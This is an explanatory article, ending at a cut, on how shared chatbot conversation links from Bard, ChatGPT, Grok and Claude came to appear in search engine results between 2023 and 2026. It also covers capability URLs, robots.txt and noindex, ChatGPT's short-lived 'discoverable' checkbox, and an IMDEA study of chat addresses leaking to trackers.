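# Public search indexing of shared chatbot conversation links

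## Share links, search indexes and the episodes from 2023 to 2026

A share link is a web address that a chatbot creates for one conversation, and anyone who has the link can open it. People use share links to show a chat to a friend or colleague. Several times since 2023, Google and other search engines have listed the shared pages in their results, so strangers who were never sent a link could find and read the conversations.

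In 2025, Google indexed some Grok chats that Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, had shared with his team, according to eWeek's *Grok AI’s Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025). Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Bing and DuckDuckGo listed Grok chats too. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that Forbes, which broke the story, had contacted two Grok users whose chats were on Google. Neither had known that the pages were public.

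Users of Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini), OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have had the same surprise. The number of listed chats ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

### How a private chat gets into a search engine

Chats with these services are private by default. When a user presses the share button and confirms, the company puts a copy of the conversation on the web at a new address. The copy is a snapshot that doesn't include later messages unless the user updates it. Claude's public links work this way, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, and so do links from personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

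Anyone who has a public Claude link can open it without a Claude account. Strangers can't open it unless they get the address, which Anthropic describes as a long random string that nobody can guess. But a recipient can forward or post the link, and neither company lets users limit such a link to named people. Claude now has an alternative, which is the default. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* describes it as an email invitation that opens only for the invited email address.

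A search engine has to find a page before it can list it. No central register of web pages exists, so Google uses crawlers, which are programs that follow links and download the pages they reach. Google then analyses the downloaded text and stores it in its search index, the large database of known pages from which it draws search results. A crawler can find a page with an unguessable address once that address appears somewhere it visits. Someone may have pasted the address into a forum thread or a blog post, or the chatbot's own website may have published it, as Nolan reports that Grok's did.

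De-indexing removes a page from a search index but leaves the page on the web, where anyone with the link can still open it.

Website owners have two standard ways to restrict search engines, and people often confuse them. One is a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which addresses on the site they may not fetch. If other sites link to a blocked page, a search engine can still list its address, usually without a description. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* states that the file is not a mechanism for keeping a web page out of Google. Compliance is also voluntary, so reputable crawlers follow the file but others may not.

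The second tool is noindex, an instruction to search engines not to list a page. A website can put it in the page's code or in the response headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. Google drops a page from its results once its crawler has read the instruction, even if other sites link to the page. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* explains that the crawler has to fetch the page to read the instruction, so a robots.txt block on the same page can prevent noindex from working. Neither tool secures a page against a crawler that ignores it, so Google recommends a password for that purpose.

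Nearly every account of these episodes mentions a site: search, which limits results to a single website or to addresses on it that begin in a particular way. The query site:chatgpt.com/share, for example, limits Google's results to pages from the part of the ChatGPT website that holds shared chats. The person searching needs no name, topic or link. Such a search can show that chats are in the index, but it is a poor way to count them because, according to Google's *site* operator page, it doesn't necessarily return every indexed address. Without a further search term, the order of the results is also fairly random.

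### Five episodes

In each of the five episodes below, journalists or users made the first public report, not the companies that ran the chatbots. *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google Search* (Çelebi, 2025) credits the ChatGPT story to an exclusive article in Fast Company. Forbes reported the Grok case three weeks later and then a first batch of Claude chats, which Tech2 dates to September 2025. The second Claude episode began on a weekend in July 2026, when members of a Reddit forum about Claude passed around a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared conversations, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). The technology site 404 Media published *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* the following Monday.

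| Date | Chatbot | First reported by | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Google Bard | Gagan Ghotra, a search consultant, on X | Share pages lacked a noindex instruction |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT | Fast Company | An opt-in setting allowed shared chats to appear in searches |
| August 2025 | Grok | Forbes | Share links were open to search engines, with no warning to users |
| September 2025 | Claude | Forbes | Google listed publicly posted links despite a block on crawlers |
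| July 2026 | Claude | Reddit users, then 404 Media | A robots.txt block hid the noindex instruction from Google |

The entry for July 2026 is the least certain. It rests on checks described in Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*. The journal's writer ran them on 27 July, after the chats had reportedly disappeared from the results, and could not establish what Claude's servers had sent to Google when Google first discovered the addresses. The cause given for the 2025 Claude episode is Anthropic's own explanation. According to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, a spokesperson told Forbes that the company actively blocked search engines' crawlers and that the chats were visible only because users had posted the links online.

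The episodes involved different technical failures and different repairs, but news coverage tended to treat them as one mistake that several companies had made in turn. Nolan wrote in 2026 of "versions of the same mistake", and said that chatbot share links in general "were automatically published and left open to search engines". That description fits Grok but not ChatGPT, where a user had to opt in and saw a disclaimer, as Nolan had reported a year earlier. It fits Claude badly, since Anthropic had taken steps to keep crawlers away. The episodes do look alike to users, because in each one a link meant for a few people led to a page that anyone could find.

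A share link opens one conversation that its user chose to share and, as Nolan points out, gives no access to the rest of the account, so none of these episodes involved hacking. They also differ from what happened in June 2025, when people posted chats to the public feed in Meta's AI app, seemingly by accident, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*. Trackers embedded in chatbot sites are a separate issue too, because they pass data about visitors to other companies whether or not anyone presses a share button.

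### The precedent: Google Bard in 2023

In late September 2023 Gagan Ghotra, a consultant on search rankings, posted a screenshot on X of a site: search for bard.google.com/share that showed other people's conversations with Bard. One user had asked for tips on spotting otters in Singapore and another for ways to improve their writing with Bard, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results*. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, replied on 26 September that Bard let people choose to share chats, but that Google did not intend its search engine to index them and was working on a block. About 24 hours later the Bard team disallowed the /share path in robots.txt, according to a postscript to Schwartz's *Google to block Bard’s shared chats from showing in Google Search*. By 28 September the chats were gone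 from the results. In a statement that day, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), Jack Krawczyk of the Bard team said that Google had indexed only those shared chats that were linked from blog posts, forums or other public pages, and that it had now removed them and blocked shared chats from search listings.

Accounts of the cause emphasize different but compatible factors. Search Engine Roundtable pointed to the robots.txt file, which had not blocked crawlers from the share pages. The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that the share feature "wasn't correctly setting a noindex parameter", which he took to be a mistake and not a design decision. Krawczyk's statement explains how the crawler found the addresses. Willison also told Fast Company that ChatGPT had a similar share button at the time and that its share pages included code to keep them out of search engines.

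The first fix, a robots.txt block, was an odd choice for Google, which itself advises against using robots.txt for this job. On 27 September, the day of the block, the search specialist Glenn Gabe pointed out on X that Google could still list the blocked addresses without their content, and said the Bard team should use the removals tool for pages already in the index. Sullivan replied that removing Google's own addresses from its search results could be more complicated than removing those of other sites, and that the blocking would change a little before it settled down. John Mueller of Google's search team wrote that, under Google's "honest results policy", search staff would not help the Bard team work it out, and that public documentation on noindex and robots.txt was available.

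The chats also appeared in ordinary searches, without the site: operator. Google used at least one Bard conversation as a featured snippet, a boxed extract shown prominently in the results, for a query about why Google was so slow to index someone's blog posts. Search Engine Roundtable also raised the concern that, because Bard could check its answers against Google Search, its own indexed output might affect whether those answers appeared to be confirmed.

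The exposure also went back further than early reports implied. Search Engine Roundtable wrote that Google had launched shared conversations about a week before, but Hackread's *Google Indexed Trove of Bard AI User Chats in Search Results* (2023) found indexed chats that dated from July. VentureBeat had said that private emails might appear in the results, but withdrew the claim after a Google spokesperson explained that users could not share chats that used Bard's new connections to Gmail, Google Docs and Google Drive.

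People argued most about whether users had any right to be surprised. Peter J. Liu, a research scientist at Google, told Ghotra that search had picked up only conversations for which someone had clicked the share link. This was correct, but some critics took it as an attempt to play the matter down. Ghotra replied that most users wouldn't know that sharing a chat could put it in search results, and had thought of the feature as a way to show a conversation to a friend or colleague who had the address.

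Willison based the same objection on the wording in Bard's share dialog, "Let anyone with the link see what you've selected". He argued that people read this to mean that only those who receive the link from the user will see the chat. The sentence was still literally true after the indexing, because a search engine gives the link to anyone who searches. Krawczyk later described the same step as a user confirming "a public link", but the sentence Willison quoted does not contain the word "public".

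Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face was harsher, calling the indexing "creepy and underhanded" for anyone used to the norms of Google's other products. According to Fast Company Middle East, Mitchell drew a comparison with Google Docs and Google Drive, where business users get a warning when they share something outside their organisation. The comparison is loose, because that warning is about outsiders in general and not search engines, but it shows that Google knew how to warn people when they shared something that their audience might be wider than they intended.

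## What the share button publishes

### From the click to the live page

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini let users share either a whole conversation or a single response. When the user presses "Create link" or a similar button, the service saves a copy of the selected text as it stands at that moment and generates an address for it. Each address has a fixed beginning, such as chatgpt.com/share/ or g.co/gemini/share/, followed by an identifier unique to that copy. According to OpenAI, a new ChatGPT link can take a short time to start working.

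From then on, the company's server sends the public share page to any browser that requests its address, without requiring a login. For an ordinary chat page, a server normally checks first that the visitor is signed in to the right account, usually through a cookie that the browser stored when the user signed in.

Perplexity, an AI search service, instead gives each conversation a permanent address from the start. When a user shares the conversation with everyone, that same address becomes public. This description comes from LeakyLM, a website where researchers at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, published early results on chatbot privacy in May 2026.

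### What the copy contains

A snapshot of a whole conversation includes every message sent before the user clicked the share button, even early ones the user may have forgotten. According to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, a Claude snapshot also includes artifacts, which are the separate documents, charts and small programs Claude makes during a chat. A link to one of ChatGPT's scheduled tasks shows the task's full instructions, its schedule and the time zone in which the user set it up.

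A shared page usually omits the user's account name. Google doesn't add the user's name or account to a Gemini share page or its URL. ChatGPT links are anonymous by default, although OpenAI warns that some existing or older links may display their creator's name. But the shared snapshot includes whatever the user typed, so someone who shares a chat in which they pasted their CV publishes their name and probably their phone number.

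The services differ most in how they treat uploaded files. Claude's public links omit attached files. ChatGPT's links can include uploaded files and images, and anyone who opens a shared Gemini chat can see and download the images in it.

Leaving a file out of a shared chat doesn't keep its contents private, because a chatbot's answers often quote or summarise it. DuckDuckGo warns users of its chatbot service, Duck.ai, about this in *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*. The same problem affects data from other services that a user has connected to Claude, because a shared link hides the raw data but still shows Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, if Claude has used someone's linked bank accounts, for example, a public link shows any account figures that appear in the conversation and any chart that Claude drew from them.

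Some share pages contain more than the visible conversation. Grok's include a screenshot of the chat, for link previews on social networks, and a text description of the screenshot that contains the exact words of a message. The screenshot has its own address, and LeakyLM found that the screenshot opened without a login.

Readers can only view a shared conversation on Claude, but on ChatGPT and Gemini they can also continue it, which saves a separate copy in their own account.

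### Why nobody can guess the address

Web engineers use the term "capability URL" for an address that grants access by itself. Password-reset emails, private Google Calendar feeds and "secret" files on the programming site GitHub all use this design. The standard guidance is Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, a document from the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards.

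The design is attractive mainly because the recipient needs no account and can pass the access on without asking anyone. Tennison gives the example of a person arranging a meeting between several organisations who doesn't know everyone who should attend. The organiser can send one link to a contact at each organisation and let the contacts forward it to the right colleagues. A share link is convenient for the same reasons, but because any recipient can forward it, its owner can't control who receives it.

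The address must be hard to guess. If a service numbered its shared chats 1, 2, 3, anyone could read them all by counting. Tennison therefore recommends an identifier with at least 120 random bits, each of which doubles the number of possibilities. A version 4 UUID, a common identifier written as 32 hexadecimal digits, meets this standard because 122 of its 128 bits are random and the format fixes the other 6.

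Suppose a service has 100 million live share links of this kind, and an attacker can try a billion addresses a second. There are 2¹²², or about 5.3 × 10³⁶, possible identifiers. Since 10⁸ of them lead to a chat, the attacker needs about 5.3 × 10²⁸ guesses on average to hit the first one. That would take 5.3 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 1.7 trillion years. Real attackers would be much slower, because every guess is a request to the company's server, which can block them.

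Only the random part of an address counts in this calculation, not the fixed beginning or any readable words. Perplexity puts up to about 30 characters of the user's first question into a conversation's address. This lengthens the address but mainly lets anyone who sees it know what the chat is about.

The number of random bits in each company's share links is uncertain. Anthropic promises only a long random string, and the help pages of OpenAI, Google and xAI don't give a figure either. LeakyLM describes the conversation addresses of Claude and Grok as containing UUIDs but doesn't specify the version, and Tennison cautions that versions other than 4 are not random enough, so 122 bits is the most one can assume for a UUID. Shorter identifiers would be much easier to guess. With 12 random hexadecimal digits (48 bits) and the same 100 million links, an attacker making only a thousand guesses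 a second would find a chat in about 47 minutes.

### How the address gets out

A random address makes a share link hard to guess, but it doesn't keep out anyone who sees the link after a recipient forwards or posts it. xAI (2025) notes in its FAQ for Grok users that search engines may index share links posted on social media.

An address can also leak without anyone deciding to share it, because most software doesn't treat web addresses as sensitive. Web servers write them to logs in plain text, and browsers keep them in their history. People can read them off a screen during a presentation. If a page loads an image or script from another site, the browser may send that site the page's address in the Referer header. Scripts from other companies that run within the page can read the address directly. Link-shortening services and browser add-ons may also see it, and some browsers send the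 addresses people visit to a central server to check for phishing. A user can leak an address by pasting it into the address bar with a stray space, since the browser may treat it as a search query.

This list comes from Tennison, who adds that search engines can use any of these sources, so pages that rely on a secret address may end up in search results. The weakness was well known when the chatbot companies built their share buttons. The W3C group published the first draft in February 2014, almost nine years before ChatGPT existed.

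Some engineers thought the W3C group should not encourage the design at all. Noah Mendelsohn, who had taken part in the group's earlier discussions, argued in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD* that the web is not generally designed to keep addresses secret. Mendelsohn worried that wider use would lead to demands for browsers, proxies and logging software to keep addresses confidential. Browsers would have trouble doing so because they have no built-in way to tell a secret address from an ordinary one. The final guidance kept the design but told developers to weigh the alternatives first and to explain to users what could happen if a link spread widely.

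### Alternatives to an open link

Requiring readers to sign in achieves little if any free account is enough. The server also has to check whether each reader has permission to view the conversation.

Claude's email invitations require each invited person to sign in with the exact address the sharer entered. The sharer can remove one reader without affecting the others, whereas turning off a shared link cuts off everyone who has it. Unopened invitations expire after 30 days.

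Sharing this way is less convenient than using a public link, and it isn't anonymous. Recipients without a Claude account have to create one, and people who sign in through Google with a different email address see only a notice that they need access. Recipients also see the sharer's name, according to Anthropic. Someone who wants to show a chat anonymously or to a large audience still has a reason to choose a public link.

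Shared links from business plans usually open only for people in the customer's own organisation. A ChatGPT link from a Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace opens only for eligible members of that workspace. Unlike a link from a personal account, it can also show messages the user writes after sharing. Grok's business links open only for team members with a licence, according to xAI's *Grok Business / Enterprise*. Since May 2026, employees of organisations that use Gemini have been able to share a snapshot of a chat with the same controls they use for Google Drive files, according to Google's *Share chats, canvases, and generated media from the Gemini app* (2026). Public Gemini links are off for these customers until an administrator turns them on, according to Google's *Turn conversation sharing on or off*. If someone posts an organisation-only link on a public forum, a search engine's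 crawler can find the address but can't read the chat, because it has no account in that organisation.

Expiry dates also limit the damage from a leak. Duck.ai deletes shared links after 30 days and Gemini deletes them after six months by default, while ChatGPT users can't set an expiry date. But a leaked link works for anyone who finds it until it expires, and a crawler may find it within a few days.

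The table below shows who could open a shared chat in 2026. The entries for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok follow the companies' own help pages. The entry for Microsoft's Copilot is based on a May 2026 test by IMDEA researchers. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that shared chats at all nine services in the test opened without a login. The Perplexity entry also comes from the IMDEA team, which did not test business plans.

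| Chatbot | Personal accounts | Work or school plans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Anyone with the link | Eligible members of the same workspace | OpenAI |
| Claude | Invited people who sign in (default), or anyone with a public link | Members of the organisation, plus invited outsiders if an administrator allows it | Anthropic |
| Gemini | Anyone with the link | People chosen through Drive's sharing controls, or anyone with the link if an administrator allows it | Google, Google, Google |
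| Grok | Anyone with the link | Team members with a licence | xAI, xAI |
| Copilot | Anyone with the link | Not tested | Cornelißen |
| Perplexity | The owner, named people or anyone with the link, as the user chooses | Not tested | LeakyLM |

### The IMDEA Networks study

The table covers chats that someone decided to share, but the most worrying result from Madrid concerns chats that nobody had shared. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a paper by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues that followed the LeakyLM website, examined what nine chatbot services passed on to trackers, the advertising and analytics companies whose code many websites include in their pages. It covered the websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Mistral's Le Chat, and the Android apps of the eight services that have one.

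The team ran the tests in Spain in May 2026, using the Chrome browser and a Pixel 3a phone that recorded the apps' traffic. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that the researchers asked health questions that a worried patient might ask. They repeated the tests with different cookie choices (ignoring the banner, rejecting non-essential cookies or accepting everything), with guest, free and paid access, and with shared and unshared conversations. They analysed each combination only once because pilot runs had given the same results every time. One team member classified the trackers by hand. These shortcuts could affect the exact counts, but they matter less for whether a chat opens without a login, which anyone can check by pasting its address into a fresh browser.

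Five of the nine websites sent conversation addresses to trackers: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Le Chat and Perplexity. For ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat, only the user who had the conversation could open the address. A tracker could learn that a particular person had visited a particular chat, but could not read it. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *KI-Chatbots schicken Inhalte aus Gesprächen an Tracking-Firmen* that Grok's conversation addresses were open to anyone, on free and paid accounts, unless the user switched this off. Perplexity's were open to anyone if the user had the conversation without an account.

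Grok is therefore an exception to the rule that a chat stays private until its user shares it. The finding is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that users control what they share and create a public link by pressing a button.

The evidence on Perplexity is less consistent. Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, one of the researchers, told El País in *Hay chats privados de IA en abierto por internet* (2026) that the open links had been public by default until 3 April, and a passage on the LeakyLM website also suggests that guest chats stopped being public that month. Perplexity removed the Meta Pixel, Meta's tracking code, from its site on 3 April, but removing a tracker doesn't make a page private. The later paper, which includes tests from May, still describes guest chats as open and is probably more reliable.

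Most of the addresses reached the trackers through ordinary website code. A company that wants to count visitors or measure its advertising adds a tag to its pages, which is a short script from a firm such as Google or Meta. The script sends that firm the address of the page it is on, which on a news site shows which article someone is reading. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, found that common tags from Google, Meta and Microsoft's Bing do this by default, so a chatbot company that installs them passes on the identifier of every private conversation without setting anything up.

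Jazlan and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the traffic. Fifteen sent a chat's address or identifier to at least one outside company. This supports the Madrid result, although the Madrid team counted Google's own trackers on Gemini as third parties and the Davis team did not.

Other companies also received chat addresses in ways users were less likely to notice. Once a user had accepted all cookies and sent three messages, Grok's website sent the chat's address and title to an intermediate server, which forwarded them to Meta and TikTok. An ad blocker can't stop a transfer between servers, because it only controls what the browser sends. On Claude, the customer-support tool Intercom received the address of the current page about every two minutes while a user was signed in, regardless of their cookie choices. LeakyLM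 reports that rejecting cookies did stop Claude's Meta Pixel and stopped Claude from forwarding data to eleven advertising and marketing platforms.

Pressing the share button gave trackers more data. Companies with code on a share page can see the whole conversation, and the researchers counted nine such companies across the nine services. TikTok's code on Grok's share pages collected the preview screenshot and the message text that came with it.

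The researchers say they have no evidence that a tracking company read anyone's chats. To test whether anyone followed links inside shared Grok conversations, they planted bait links there and recorded 70 visits from 70 different internet addresses in 14 countries, some of them days after the conversation. Something had evidently read the text and found the links, but it isn't clear who or what was behind the visits. The visits may have come from xAI's own automated systems, since Perplexity repeatedly fetched test links in its own conversations, even when prompted not to.

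Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium has accepted the paper for publication in July 2027. The researchers told xAI about the open addresses on 17 April 2026 and received no reply. Cornelißen reported that when the researchers checked again on 10 September, anyone with the address of a Grok conversation could still open it.

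## ChatGPT's option to make a shared chat discoverable

Of the four chatbots in these episodes, only ChatGPT asked users whether a shared chat could appear in search results. For about three months in 2025, its share dialog had a checkbox for this. OpenAI removed the checkbox a day after Fast Company reported what people had made public. Because users had a choice, the debate about ChatGPT has mostly been about whether they understood what they were choosing.

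### The share dialog

When a user pressed Share, ChatGPT displayed the notice "Anyone with the URL will be able to view your shared chat", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT chats are now appearing in Google search*. A second button created the link and opened a dialog headed "Public link created". *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) includes a screenshot of this dialog.

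The dialog opened with a notice that the public link now existed and that the user could manage shared chats in Settings. Below this was an unchecked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the sentence "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. The sentence was more direct than the label, but it was in a smaller, greyer font, as Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* points out. The dialog also contained the link's address, a black "Copy link" button and icons for posting the link to LinkedIn, Reddit or X.

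The link already worked when the checkbox appeared, so a friend could open it whether or not the user ticked the box. The checkbox affected only whether search engines could show the chat. The dialog didn't explain this, mention Google, or state that strangers would be able to find the chat.

The word "public" may have added to the confusion. On YouTube, people can find a "public" video by searching, while an "unlisted" video opens for anyone with its address but stays out of search results. OpenAI called a ChatGPT link public even when the box was unchecked, and used "discoverable" for pages that search engines could list.

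### When the option appeared, and on which devices

OpenAI's help page gives the best evidence of when the option appeared. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compared two archived versions. On 26 April 2025, the page still stated that shared links "are not indexed by search engines" and that OpenAI intended them for direct sharing between individuals. Two days later, it stated that links did not appear in search results by default but that users could "manually enable" indexing when they shared a chat.

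If OpenAI changed the page on the day it launched the option, the option lasted 94 days. But OpenAI may not have updated the page and the product at the same time, since Windows Central found that the page still described the option after OpenAI had announced its removal. The launch could therefore have come somewhat before or after 28 April. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* says only that OpenAI introduced the feature quietly earlier in the year. Goodwin writes in *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* that it didn't appear to have been widely promoted.

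On the day of the withdrawal, someone on X quoted the older help text, which said that shared links were "not designed to show up in public search results", and asked OpenAI to explain it. That text is consistent with Willison's 2023 finding that ChatGPT's share pages contained code to keep them out of search engines. But a user who read the help page in early April and shared a chat in June would have relied on an outdated description.

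It is less clear whether people saw the checkbox on their phones. TechRadar's instructions for sharing a chat did not mention a checkbox in either the mobile app or the browser. The dialog in Willison's screenshot looks like the desktop version, because its social network icons match OpenAI's later description of sharing on a computer. In a phone's browser, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, ChatGPT may open the phone's own sharing menu instead, so the choices can differ. But that description dates from 2026, so it doesn't establish what the apps showed a year earlier.

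OpenAI's announcement doesn't settle the matter either. The company said it had removed the feature from "@ChatGPTapp", the name of the product's X account, which covers the website as well as the phone apps. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT removes the ability for conversations to be displayed by search engines* changed this to "the ChatGPT app".

### From the first report to the withdrawal

Fast Company published its article on 30 July 2025, after a site: search for the fixed part of ChatGPT's share addresses had returned nearly 4,500 conversations. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* suggested ordinary reasons for pressing Share, such as sending a chat to a close friend on WhatsApp or keeping the address for later. Luiza Jarovsky, a privacy advocate, posted further examples on X, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI pulls searchable chats from ChatGPT*.

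The opening of the Fast Company article suggests that pressing Share was enough to put a chat on Google. The article explains only further down that shared links were not supposed to appear in searches by default and that users had to make them discoverable manually. Some other outlets left this out. TechRadar said that a chat became public as soon as the user pressed "Share link", and that Google could then include it in its results. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats will now show up in Google search, which is alarming* criticized the share button for not mentioning Google, although its writer admitted to never having shared a chat.

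*OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI at first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear". News outlets disagree about where it said this. Engadget attributes the phrase to Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, in Fast Company's report, while PC Gamer cites Ars Technica. Fast Company originally reported that OpenAI and Google declined to comment, so the remark probably came later.

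On 31 July, Stuckey announced on X that OpenAI had removed the option. In the statement, which Goodwin reproduces in full, Stuckey called it a "short-lived experiment" to help people discover useful conversations. Stuckey noted that users had opted in, first by picking a chat to share and then by ticking the box, but said OpenAI had concluded that the feature created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". Stuckey said the removal would reach all users by the following morning and that the company was also working to remove the listed chats from search engines.

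In his statement, Stuckey admitted that the feature made accidental sharing likely, but he did not say whether the label was at fault, how many people had ticked the box, or how OpenAI had judged the risk before the launch.

Some coverage made the clean-up sound faster than OpenAI had promised. Bitdefender's *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy* applied the next-morning deadline to the search results as well. Stuckey had set no date for those, and OpenAI could hardly have guaranteed one because each search engine controls its own index. Bitdefender found that Google had largely cleared the pages, but Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave still listed some.

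According to *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online*, by the marketing agency Growtika, OpenAI added noindex and nofollow tags to the share pages (nofollow tells search engines not to follow a page's links) and asked Google to remove the pages from its results. Growtika also noticed that ChatGPT's robots.txt file still allowed crawlers to fetch share pages, and presented this as an oversight by OpenAI. The setting was correct, because a robots.txt block would have prevented Google from seeing the new noindex tags.

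### Whether the label was clear enough

OpenAI had a reasonable case that users knew what they were doing. The box was unchecked by default, so someone who hurried through the dialog and copied the link left their chat out of search results. The text mentioned web searches. Even a person who thought this meant a search inside ChatGPT had some reason to pause, because "allows" suggests giving access to someone else, and users don't need permission to find their own chats. Users had also accepted some risk by sharing at all, since a recipient could forward the link or take a screenshot.

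Willison was responding to commentators who held roughly this view and were baffled that anyone could be confused. He called "discoverable" insider jargon. The sentence about web searches was better, but users still had to know a surprising amount to make an informed choice. They had to understand that an address can be impossible to guess yet open to anyone who has it. They also had to know that "web searches" meant public search engines such as Google, that these engines keep indexes, and that a site like ChatGPT can decide whether its pages go into them.

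Some of these requirements are too strict. A person can understand that strangers may find their chat on Google without knowing what an index is. A more serious problem is that the sentence didn't make clear whose searches it meant. ChatGPT called its own feature for looking things up online "web search", so a user could easily have thought that the checkbox was related to that feature, or that it would help them find the chat again later.

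PC Gamer suggested two other misreadings. Users might have mistaken the checkbox for a request to accept terms of service, because it appeared while they were sharing something. They might also have thought that a chat had to be "discoverable" before a friend could see it. Users who read the dialog's heading would have seen that the link already existed, which contradicted the second misreading.

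Willison doubted that many people read such things at all. He argued that users look for the shortest path to what they want, and that many may have learned to say yes to any question that gets in the way. Haste alone can't explain why users ticked the box, because the shortest path through this dialog was to leave the box alone and press "Copy link". The explanation depends on the habit of agreeing, which years of cookie banners and licence agreements could well have produced.

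Willison argued that the option made almost no sense, because very few people who want to show a chat to someone also want it on Google. A user who saw the checkbox could therefore reasonably conclude that it meant something else. The option did have some uses, since a person who had worked out a helpful set of prompts might want a wider audience, and Goodwin describes the aim as spreading knowledge that people had generated with ChatGPT. Willison accepted that the option had value for a tiny group, but thought that the harm to everyone else greatly outweighed that value and that OpenAI was right to remove the option.

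A label such as "Let anyone find this chat on Google" would have removed most of the ambiguity and might have prevented some of the mistakes. Growtika argued that the checkbox should have been in the advanced settings, with a second confirmation or a stronger explanation of what "discoverable" meant. Users could delete shared links in Settings, so the agency was wrong to say they had no way to revoke one. Its complaint that people received no alert when their chat appeared in a search engine was more justified.

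Meta's AI app may show that clear wording isn't enough. Its share menu had a "Post to feed" button and text stating that anyone would be able to see the conversation. Willison thought this text was excellent, yet people had posted humiliating chats to the feed, apparently without realising it. But he took his screenshot of the menu in August, about seven weeks after the news coverage. He acknowledged that Meta might have changed the text in the meantime, so the people who posted by accident may have seen different wording.

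The other choice in Meta's menu, a link for sharing the conversation "with specific people", was less clear than Willison's praise implied. In the IMDEA test of May 2026, anyone could open Meta AI's shared chats. A user who took Meta's wording literally would have misunderstood the link much as many ChatGPT users apparently did.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, objected to the indexing itself, not only the label. She told Fast Company that as a privacy scholar she knew such data was not private, but that "not private" can mean many things, and she was astonished that Google was logging such sensitive conversations. A chat stored on OpenAI's servers, a chat that a friend can open and a chat that appears on Google are all "not private", but they have very different audiences. A user who is warned only that a link is public doesn't know which of these audiences to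 expect.

Véliz also called the episode further confirmation that OpenAI was not trustworthy and did not take privacy seriously. That is a harsh conclusion to draw from an option that was off by default, and the article quotes nothing from Véliz about the checkbox. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, made a more limited criticism in the same article, saying that people expect to use tools like ChatGPT completely privately and that many don't fully grasp that the platforms have features that could leak what they write.

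### Evidence of what users understood

The critics relied on their reading of the dialog and their experience of how people use software, and did not test the dialog on users. Fast Company cited a survey in which nearly half of the Americans surveyed said they had used language models for psychological support in the past year. This helps explain why the exposed chats were so personal, but it doesn't show what the respondents thought a share link did.

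The chats themselves are better evidence. Fast Company found conversations in which people described their sex lives, traumas and family histories in detail. Probably few of them wanted strangers to find these chats on Google, though ChatGPT did not display their names and a few may have felt anonymous enough not to mind. Some users very likely made their chats discoverable by mistake, but the content can't show how common this was.

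OpenAI's withdrawal of the option is also evidence, since the company could see how many people had ticked the box and what kinds of chats they had shared. Stuckey admitted that the risk of accidental sharing was too high. But the company withdrew the option within a day, under heavy criticism, and might have done so even if its data showed that most people had understood it.

The number of listed chats is weak evidence of how confusing the label was, because ChatGPT had so many users. Morris reported that it was about to reach 700 million a week. If just one in 100,000 of them had shared a chat and ticked the box by mistake, that would have been 7,000 people, more than Fast Company's search returned. A few thousand accidents are therefore equally compatible with a label that nearly everyone understood and with one that confused most of the people who ticked the box, if only a few thousand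 ever did. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many people saw the checkbox, how many ticked it and what they thought it meant.

Later events suggest that the misunderstanding started with the link itself. Digital Trends' *That Claude chat you shared?* reported that when Claude chats appeared in search results in July 2026, many users had assumed "anyone with the link" excluded people who found the page through a search engine, even though Claude had no discoverability checkbox to misread. The same complaint had come up over Bard in 2023. These press reports don't measure how common the confusion is, but they support Willison's view that many people don't understand how an address can be both secret and public.

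Researchers could get better evidence by showing the dialog to a few hundred people, asking them to share a chat with a friend, and then asking who else could find the chat. OpenAI could have run such a test before the launch, but Stuckey's statement doesn't mention one.

### Whether every listed chat had the box ticked

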